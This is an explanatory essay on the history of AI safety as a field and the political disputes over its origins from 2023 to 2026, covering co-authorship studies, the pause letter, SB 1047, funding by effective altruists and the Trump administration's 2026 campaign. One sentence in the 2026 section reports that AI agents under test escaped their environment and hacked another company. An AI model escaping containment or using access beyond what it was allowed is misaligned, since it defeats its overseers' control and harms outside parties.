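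Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. After five steps from co-author to co-author, a safety researcher could reach 16.9 per cent of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. The gap is real, but 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both sides. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two communities, but the figure was 86.4 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the network's structure.

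The study provides little information about engineers. None of its twelve conferences is a safety engineering conference, and Roytburg and Miller built their list of safety keywords from surveys organised around the five problems of 2016. A system-safety specialist who publishes at an engineering conference does not appear in their network. They measured a division between two groups that both publish in computer science.

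### Should the method define the field?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would settle the question of its ancestry by definition. They point out that, to be distinctive, such a definition must admit only projects that use engineering methods. It would then exclude proposals to license the training of very large models, as well as Bostrom's arguments, and few people in the field would accept that.

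They judge a definition by whether it explains why the usual examples belong together and whether adopting it would help to reduce harm. They think a definition restricted to future catastrophes fails the first standard, since a language model produces hate speech and gives instructions for making bombs for the same reason, that both were in its training data. For the second standard, they imagine three research communities that choose projects by how much harm each project might prevent. One has no other restriction, one accepts only work on catastrophes, and one accepts only engineering. The two restricted communities would sometimes have to turn down the project that might prevent more harm.

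This last argument is weaker than it seems, because a community that considers everything may be worse at particular tasks than one that specialises, which is why medicine has cardiologists. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that cardiologists do not claim to speak for all of medicine, whereas people who worry about catastrophe often speak for "AI safety" when governments ask for advice. Their broad definition would make Leveson's successors full members of the field whenever they work on AI, but it would not show that they had any part in founding it.

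### Crashes that the taxonomy missed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) criticized the 2016 agenda more sharply. It took three of the agenda's five problems and looked for real accidents that fitted them.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate safe exploration with the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software had not recognised a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could review how the drivers behaved but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe say that investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The NTSB's formal finding was less one-sided than their account. It put the driver's distraction first and listed Uber's failings as contributing causes.

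In a 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, the car's automated system did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Theorists had written about making sure that people can interrupt an AI system, and this driver could have taken over at any time. But he had come to rely on the automation and did not understand its limits, so he did not take over. Wiener had feared much the same of operators in general.

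Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Without access to patient records, the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a new drug based on evidence from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung-cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The centre ended the project before doctors trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

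Raji and Dobbe conclude that the agenda focuses on what the developer controls, such as the reward function and the training data, and neglects engineering practice, where safety problems are often worst and easiest to fix. They also object to the assumption that designers mean well. Facial recognition, for instance, requires millions of people's faces, so it invades privacy even when the finished system does exactly what its makers want.

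Their three cases were not a random sample and cannot show how often such causes matter, but they count strongly against the idea that technical AI safety descends from system safety. Inattentive operators, overtrusted automation and managers who ignore their own procedures are standard subjects in Leveson's discipline. Researchers trained in it would hardly have left these subjects out of an agenda for preventing accidents. Dobbe's own "System Safety and Artificial Intelligence" (2022) makes the connection explicit by offering AI developers lessons from the older discipline.

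### Sharing methods without sharing a history

Defenders of the engineering account can reply that two fields may use the same methods even if neither learned from the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who reject the engineering definition, still accept that much of the technical work can be understood as engineering. Detecting unusual inputs is a way to estimate reliability, and studying badly specified rewards is a way to identify hazards, both of which are familiar tasks in aircraft engineering.

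The reply is correct, but accepting it means giving up the historical claim. If resemblance is enough to make someone an ancestor, Leveson is an ancestor of AI safety only in the sense that Wiener was an ancestor of Yudkowsky. Some of the resemblance may also come from older work that several fields inherited. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of the mathematics of optimal control, and Leveson's later theory treats accidents as failures of feedback and control, so both draw partly on the engineering tradition in which Wiener worked.

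The worriers also sometimes borrowed the engineers' vocabulary. In 2013 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox published "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" in a philosophy journal. They called for machines that would provably keep human-friendly values even while improving themselves, which was also Yudkowsky's programme. While running Yudkowsky's institute, Muehlhauser published interviews with verification specialists, including one in 2014 with André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon, who worked on the aircraft proofs that *Concrete Problems* praised two years later.

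Separate roots are therefore easiest to document for two of the five problems, safe exploration and distributional shift. For both, the 2016 paper cites a large literature that developed independently of fears of superintelligence. Dobbe, Weidinger and others deliberately brought system safety into the field later.

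## How were origin stories used in the regulation fights of 2023 to 2025?

People arguing over AI regulation between 2023 and 2025 hardly ever mentioned safety engineers. Critics said that AI safety came from effective altruists, longtermists or transhumanists, and its defenders responded by citing Turing, Hinton and Bengio. The critics agreed far more about these origins than about policy, since some wanted stricter rules on the harm AI was already doing and others wanted as few rules as possible.

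### The pause letter

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. Signatories included Bengio, Russell, Selman and Elon Musk.

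To support the claim that AI could pose profound risks to humanity, the first footnote cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's *Human Compatible* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". In that last work, a 2021 paper, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues had argued that large language models string words together without understanding them, and that building ever larger ones does social and environmental damage.

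The four researchers who wrote the paper objected within days in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm, and said the Future of Life Institute was generally aligned with a vision of enhanced posthumans colonising space. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products put out. They also wanted a say for people AI already affected, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering its outputs. Other critics claimed that longtermism had roots in eugenics, according to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*.

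The claim about the institute was largely fair. Jaan Tallinn, who had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays, was a co-founder, and in *Life 3.0* Tegmark looks forward to life spreading through the cosmos. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk also gave $1.5 million to Bostrom's institute at Oxford through the Future of Life Institute, a figure that *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres* takes from Torres.

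The claim was much weaker as a description of the signatories. Tallinn and the head of Yudkowsky's institute signed, but so did the economist Daron Acemoglu, who writes about automation and wages, and the privacy campaigner Marc Rotenberg. The letter also addressed some present harms. It asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and called for watermarks, audits and liability for harm. Gebru and her colleagues acknowledged that they agreed with several of its recommendations, some of which they had made themselves.

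They also pointed to a footnote that listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, as though it had not already done great harm. The wording was clumsy, but the institute mentioned eugenics as something society had been right to stop, which would be odd if the institute were an heir of the eugenicists.

The institute answered the charge of neglect in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It said that it was deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", was unpersuaded. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

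No laboratory paused after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for a six-month pause. Six months later, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the institute claimed that the letter had started the global conversation about AI risk and listed what had followed, including a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission had proposed that law in April 2021, two years before the letter, so the list is weak evidence that the letter caused these events.

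### Turing goes to the Senate

Campaigners and journalists soon used ancestry in the opposite way. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among the signatories of the one-sentence statement on extinction. Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, introduced Hinton as "a godfather of AI". Campaigners and journalists often used this title because it implied that someone who helped create the technology would be unlikely to invent reasons to fear it.

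In July, Russell cited Turing's 1951 prediction to a Senate subcommittee and said almost everyone had ignored it. Bengio testified at the same hearing. The policy at stake was licensing, and in September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models.

Russell quoted Turing accurately, and the quotation was relevant evidence for a senator wondering whether the worry was respectable. But a critic could point out that men racing to build the technology had signed the May statement, which made it harder to present the worry as purely scientific.

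### Andreessen's enemies

Marc Andreessen thought Washington was having a "hysterical freakout" about AI, Shin (2023) reported in Fortune's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. He responded that June with a 7,000-word essay. In a passage quoted in Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults*, he called the people worried about AI risk a cult that had attracted some real experts and a number of wealthy donors, including, until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors until FTX collapsed in November 2022.

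Andreessen explained the demand for regulation with an old story about Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers quietly welcomed the ban because it made them rich. He compared the people he called a cult to the Baptists, and AI executives to the bootleggers, because he said the executives hoped that licences would keep out new competitors. This theory requires the demand for regulation to have both an ideological and a commercial origin, and Andreessen's allies were still using it two years later.

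Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" appeared on 16 October 2023, about a week before he was due at one of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's private forums on AI. He wrote that a campaign of "demoralization" against technology had been running for six decades under such names as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". He called its ideas zombies, many of them "derived from Communism", according to the passage reproduced in a forum post titled *Marc Andreessen*. He also claimed that the precautionary principle, the rule that society should guard against serious harm before the science is certain, was invented to stop nuclear power. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* quotes his argument that AI would prevent deaths, so anyone who slowed it down would be responsible for them.

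Andreessen's account is poor history. Bostrom had coined "existential risk" about twenty years earlier, not sixty, after several years among Extropians, who wanted markets in place of government. Historians usually trace the precautionary principle to West German air pollution law of the early 1970s. Andreessen's own list of "patron saints" includes Ray Kurzweil, so he and the people he called a cult share an influence. He also put "existential risk" and "tech ethics" on one list of enemies, although the people who used those two phrases had spent that spring attacking each other.

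The writer Brian Merchant replied with his own origin story, telling 404 Media that Andreessen's ideology was about 200 years old and went back to the first factory owners. He said the Luddites had objected less to machines than to owners who used them to force people into factories and push down wages. He thought critics of technology companies now wanted much the same thing, a say in how companies use machines. This comparison is also selective. It fits the critics who wanted rules on present harms, but it fits Yudkowsky badly because he objects to the machine itself.

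### Politico's reports

On 13 October 2023, three days before the manifesto, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's article "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington". In Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised its report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a fellow, as did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. This was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay for staff on loan to the government. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed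 fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

In December Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised the American government since the 1940s, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. According to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, were well-known effective altruists who had worked together in Biden's White House. Matheny had also worked at Bostrom's institute at Oxford and in 2007 had published an article on reducing the risk of human extinction.

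Nobody seriously disputed the funding. An entry in *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, posted on LessWrong, describes Open Philanthropy as the main financial backer of both effective altruism and AI safety. The dispute was over how much influence the money had bought. RAND said it had given initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that its staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The influence is easiest to check there, because Alstott had recommended six policies to Congress in September 2023 and all six appeared in the order.

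But the order also had sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, which addressed many of the demands that Gebru and her colleagues had made in March. Politico's origin story therefore fits only one important part of the order.

The people Bordelon quoted worried that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would bind companies now. Conservatives drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The Daily Caller News Foundation called the funders "left-wing", and in April 2024 The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* warned that effective altruists were infiltrating federal agencies to impose harsh restrictions on most Americans. Its example was Paul Christiano, whom the government had just made head of safety at the new US AI Safety Institute. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated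 Washington* made much the same complaint about him.

The Federalist said that Christiano believed in a "50/50" chance of AI causing human extinction. He had given those odds for "doom", by which he meant something broader than extinction. In an April 2023 post, he put the chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 per cent, and the chance that humanity would have irreversibly spoiled its future by then at 46 per cent. He had also helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so he belonged to the field's technical side as much as to effective altruism.

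The socialist magazine Jacobin offered a third version. Its article *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) blamed the movement's think tanks for encouraging hostility to China by describing AI as an arms race, rather than for making rules too weak or too strict. Open Philanthropy did fund the founding of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny first directed. But national security hawks with no interest in effective altruism also wanted export controls on advanced chips, as the Washington Examiner notes, and they had far more power in Washington.

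Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an official inquiry based on the reports. In a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) that September, he asked RAND to explain its part in the order and to name everyone who had worked on it. He connected Open Philanthropy's grants to a different story, in which the Biden administration had censored social media and now wanted to control what AI could tell people. He called the government's AI standards "woke". Some of RAND's work did concern misinformation, but the reporting requirements in Section 4 were about dangerous capabilities, which effective altruists had cared about for reasons that had little to do with social media.

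Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which gets the direction of the funding wrong. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune at Facebook, and it had given OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. Open Philanthropy did have close ties to both companies. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

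By then the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Who was behind SB 1047?

California's Senate Bill 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was the most important state bill on AI in 2024. The final version applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could have been taken to court if they failed to take reasonable care and the model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

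Opponents pointed to one of the bill's sponsors, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The center had organised the extinction statement of 2023 and received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. LeCun wrote that such regulation rested on an illusion of existential risk pushed by a handful of "delusional think-tanks". Others accused the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, of hoping to profit, because he had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety. He gave up his shares that summer.

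Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that it was the bare minimum for effective regulation. Supporters also looked into their opponents' financial ties. Andreessen's firm led much of the campaign against the bill, and it had invested in the start-up of Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote the best-known academic criticism of it.

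Each side described the other's connections accurately but left out a good deal. The bill had two other sponsors, a youth group called Encode Justice and an economic campaign group, Economic Security California Action. It would also have begun work on a public computing cluster, which was unrelated to extinction. Musk, who was not hostile to the industry, supported the bill. Its opponents included investors, but also Nancy Pelosi and academics who feared for open-source software.

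Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his message did not mention effective altruism. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, although a smaller model might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. People who worried about present harms had long preferred to regulate uses, so his stated reason was closer to Gebru's approach than to Andreessen's. Still, Andreessen got the veto he wanted, and pressure from companies probably mattered more than Newsom's stated reason. Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

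### Bannon against the transhumanists

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, used the transhumanist origin story to attack the AI companies. His programme *War Room* has a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, whose book *Dark Aeon* (2023) has a foreword by Bannon. Bannon and Allen argue that the men who run the technology companies want to replace human beings, or merge them with machines, and rule whoever is left. In the early summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Bannon campaigned against the plan, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

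The description fits some of its targets. In a 2017 essay called "The Merge", Altman wrote that a merger of people and machines was probably the best case for humanity, and Musk owns a company that puts implants in brains. It does much less to explain why the companies compete, since a firm can want the profits of AI without wanting posthumans. Torres, who has the opposite politics, had made a similar charge in the TESCREAL argument and also wanted strict rules. Bannon left AI safety out of his version, although the Extropian mailing list would have given him plenty of material against it. In October he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, as did Hinton and Bengio. Bannon denounces transhumanism, but Gebru and her colleagues had called the campaign's organisers believers in posthumans. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the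 letter's supporters, more than 50,000 by then, as a "bipartisan coalition".

### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco between 15 September and 6 October 2025. The Washington Post and the Guardian obtained recordings. He said that people in earlier centuries would have imagined the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but in the twenty-first century it would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. Thiel feared that a leader would use the threat of catastrophe to build a world government. On this view, international rules on AI would be a step towards tyranny. Yudkowsky's new book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, came out the day after the first lecture and called for such rules.

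Thiel was partly right. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike to enforce a worldwide halt, and such a halt would take a great deal of international power to enforce. But Yudkowsky wanted to halt only one technology, AI. The same article considered an exception for AI that works only on biology, and he still hoped that science would make people more intelligent.

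Thiel's claim also left out that he had helped fund Yudkowsky's institute in its early years. He had not turned against transhumanism either. That June, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated before saying yes, then complained that transhumanists wanted to change too little.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The Trump administration took up the suspicion of AI safety. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. In June the government removed the word "safety" from the name of the institute where Christiano had worked. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes both episodes. David Sacks, an investor who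 had worked with Thiel at PayPal, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks accused Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", much as Andreessen had accused the people he called bootleggers.

Critics turned to the Baptists next. In November, Sacks wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and the media, who had mapped hundreds of organisations that study AI risk or campaign for strict rules. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Eva Roytburg's 2025 article in Fortune, reported the claim and the replies to it. Weiss-Blatt traced most of the money to a few donors connected with effective altruism: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created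 the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She concluded that the movement was top-down, not grassroots. The dispute bore on a new attempt to override state AI laws, which Trump pursued by executive order in December.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks believed. He added that most people worried about AI because of cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not for the billionaires' reasons.

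Weiss-Blatt's figure is plausible, and the concentration of donors is real. But the billion dollars covers years of work to study or reduce existential risk, including technical research that few members of the public will read, so it is not an advertising budget. Bankman-Fried had been unable to fund anything since 2022. The other side also had money. Five technology companies spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's account, and in August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

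Sacks cited a survey as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 reports the same figures, along with others that weaken his argument. The share was 40 per cent in Canada and 36 per cent in the Netherlands, though neither country was the main target of the donors' spending. The American share had also risen by four points since 2022, a period when the propaganda should have lowered it.

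Two months earlier, the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch had reached the opposite conclusion about whom these movements served. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argued that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and its political allies, "especially from the current US administration". Sacks, that administration's chief adviser on AI, believed the same movements were paying to turn the public against it.

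## What did the Trump administration's 2026 campaign claim about AI safety's origins?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He wrote on X that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". DataRepublican, a right-wing writer on Substack, put the post's views at 170 million. A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to slow down so that people could learn to control the technology. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk broadly agreed.

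### The posts and the memo

On 14 September, President Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, that robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, adds that Trump compared fear of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments.

Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering at the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". The department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X over a picture of Trump saluting. Another post declared that the new frontier of AI belonged to "us" and not to the doomers. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration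 was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

The president and his officials cannot both be right about the same people, because those who run a hoax know it is false, while those with a deep-rooted ideology believe it. Coxon gave up his job, which fits sincere belief better than a hoax.

Critics had already used the label against Anthropic before Coxon resigned. In February the company refused to lift two restrictions on the military's use of Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on weapons that operate without people. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, threatened to cancel a $200 million contract. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, an article in a right-wing newsletter, blamed the refusal on effective altruists who thought they should set the government's rules. Forlini's (2026) *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy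 to Trump's AI villain* reported that Hegseth has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". That complaint fits the February dispute better than a dispute about extinction. Anthropic's reasons were that AI was not yet reliable enough to operate weapons by itself and that no law governed its use in mass surveillance, and neither reason depends on a view about the far future.

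*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on 24 September that a memo against effective altruism, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House, had begun circulating there that week. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo also covered abortion, veganism, rights for digital minds and the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried. The adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network, and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". Curi and Caputo note that the adviser did not directly connect Amodei with abortion or the other subjects likely to offend conservatives.

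Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders, also described the memo in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a Spanish version of his Project Syndicate article. He wrote that the memo's title presented it as opposition research, which is material a political campaign collects to damage an opponent. Such research can still be accurate, so each claim needs checking.

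### Was Amodei a founding father?

Curi and Caputo report that Trump's allies were attacking Amodei as "a founding father of the effective altruism movement". That description is wrong if it means he started the movement, because he is not known to have founded any of the groups that merged into it.

Dario Amodei was certainly close to Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, who is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. Dossier claims that the Amodeis shared a house with Karnofsky before they started the company. This is at least partly right, since Open Philanthropy disclosed when it announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017 that Dario lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Scribner cites *Time*'s finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism. The French news agency AFP still describes Dario as a key figure in the movement's early days.

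Anthropic's leaders have responded by rejecting the label "effective altruist". Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helped to write Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These statements don't settle whether the movement influenced them. People can live with effective altruists, take their money and share many of their concerns without using the label, and this probably describes Anthropic's early years fairly well.

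Effective altruism influenced Anthropic's founders, but that does not mean it decides what the company does. Dossier reports that just before the dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic loosened its safety policy because of commercial competition. Dossier presents this as evidence of hypocrisy, but it is also evidence against the idea that effective altruist doctrine controls the company.

### Who pays, and for what

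The campaign's claims about money have more support, since Moskovitz and Tallinn have funded a large share of the work on AI risk. After Coxon's post, right-wing influencers on X began asking whether the warnings were coordinated. DataRepublican credits one of them, Kevin Bass, with tracing the funding of nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Other influencers looked into the funding and repeatedly found effective altruists.

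The totals are less reliable. The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that this sum includes left-of-center political causes, grants and lobbying, so it doesn't measure spending on spreading fear about AI alone. It is also almost six times the $1 billion that David Sacks had cited the year before in his attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Bull Moose Project also claims that 99.8 per cent of political donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees went to Democrats. If the figure is right, it shows which party people at Anthropic support, but it is little evidence of where they learned to worry about AI.

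In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health and development have received much more money than AI for many years, and that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety". This is a good answer to the claim that the whole movement is a campaign about AI. But it doesn't answer the charge that AI safety depends on the movement, because a small share of the movement's money can be most of the funding for a small field.

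### Does the movement's arithmetic produce the fear?

DataRepublican makes the most developed argument that the fear of AI follows from the philosophy. In this argument, the movement gives extinction so much weight in its expected-value calculations that any chance above zero outweighs everything else, so its members do not need to explain how AI would kill everyone. DataRepublican also suspects that they would be just as frightened in a world without AI, because they would apply the same calculation to another catastrophe.

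The last point has some historical support, since Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology before he feared AI. But it does not fit Hinton, who became alarmed only when he saw what language models could do. Coxon's warning was about this decade, so it did not depend on counting future generations.

Survey evidence also counts against DataRepublican's argument. Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with effective altruism, in which 61 per cent preferred to spend the movement's resources on the present suffering of people and animals. Only 35 per cent preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. If the movement's method led inevitably to fear of AI, most members should have come to fear it by 2024. Singer thinks concern about AI has grown a good deal since then, both inside and outside the movement.

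### Singer as patriarch

The memo's author treated Singer as the movement's main forebear, calling him an important intellectual precursor and its philosophical point of reference. Singer replied that this exaggerated his importance and that the movement had many other influential philosophers, such as Ord and MacAskill. A little later, however, Singer (2026) called it "the movement I helped to launch 15 years ago" in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*.

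Singer is an odd ancestor for the "AI-doom pipeline". He says that he has never been an AI doomer and has often objected that effective altruists focus too much on extinction. His essay led people to fund malaria nets. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did much more to bring AI into the movement and would have been better evidence for the memo's thesis. But Singer's opinions on other subjects are easier to use against the movement, and he complains that the author collected the most controversial of them without showing that they had influenced any effective altruists.

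Dossier used the same opinions to make a charge of eugenics. The writer calls Singer the movement's "intellectual patriarch" and cites his view that newborn infants do not have the same claim to life as self-aware persons. The writer concludes that the movement judges human value by cognition and "skates very closely along eugenics lines". Gebru and Torres had made the charge from the left, but they traced the movement's descent from eugenics through Julian Huxley and the transhumanists. Dossier's argument rests on a resemblance between Singer's ethics and eugenics, so evidence about Huxley does not affect it. To show that the resemblance matters for AI safety, the writer would need evidence that safety researchers adopted Singer's view of infants, and Dossier offers none.

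### Sankar's Marxists

Shyam Sankar of Palantir also argued by analogy. In a September post on X, translated by Sarah Yáñez-Richards for the Spanish news agency EFE, he compared the preoccupation with AI safety to a Marxism-Leninism for the age of algorithms. He argued that Lenin's vanguard claimed special knowledge of the inevitable course of history, and that the new vanguard claims special knowledge of humanity's probable course. He thought both reached the political conclusion that a few enlightened people must restrict everybody else for their own good.

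Sankar's claim is more careful than Marc Andreessen's in 2023 that such ideas were "derived from Communism", because it doesn't require them to have Marxist origins. But it is too broad. Regulators of aircraft and medicines also restrict people based on experts' estimates of risk, and few people would call them Leninists. The comparison with Leninism is more worrying when the experts want to control the technology themselves.

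In a leader that the Hindustan Times republished, The Economist's editors defended much of effective altruism but used Lenin to make that point. They fear that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with powerful AI. They accept that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the dangers would control the technology. But more companies meant more competition, so the editors think the movement has probably sped AI up. If they are right, the administration is attacking the movement for slowing AI down, even though it has partly sped it up.

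The editors also complain that opponents of AI doomerism find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". They point out that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios that effective altruists described on blogs years earlier. A successful forecast doesn't prove that later ones will be right, but it makes "hoax" a poor description.

### Turing again

Singer answered the campaign by tracing the concern back to Alan Turing, who he said had warned in the 1950s that a superintelligent AI could eliminate its human creators. Turing predicted that machines would take control but did not say they would kill anyone. His prediction is still a fair reply to Trump's charge of a hoax, but it is a weaker reply to Michael, since effective altruists learned the argument mainly from Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

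Some of the movement's sympathizers give it more credit than Singer does, which fits the memo's account. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an effective altruist conference in New York in October, told AFP that nobody would take AI risk very seriously today without the movement's pioneers.

Critics on the left also trace the alarm about AI to these people, but their complaint is different. An editor at Talking Points Memo coined the phrase "REL nexus" for rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, and found them both among the people developing AI and among those warning about it. Gebru had called the same three movements the "real" part of TESCREAL. The memo's author accuses effective altruists of caring too much about foreigners and shrimp. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a New Republic article, argues instead that Silicon Valley's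 elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth.

### Conservatives who wanted AI vetted

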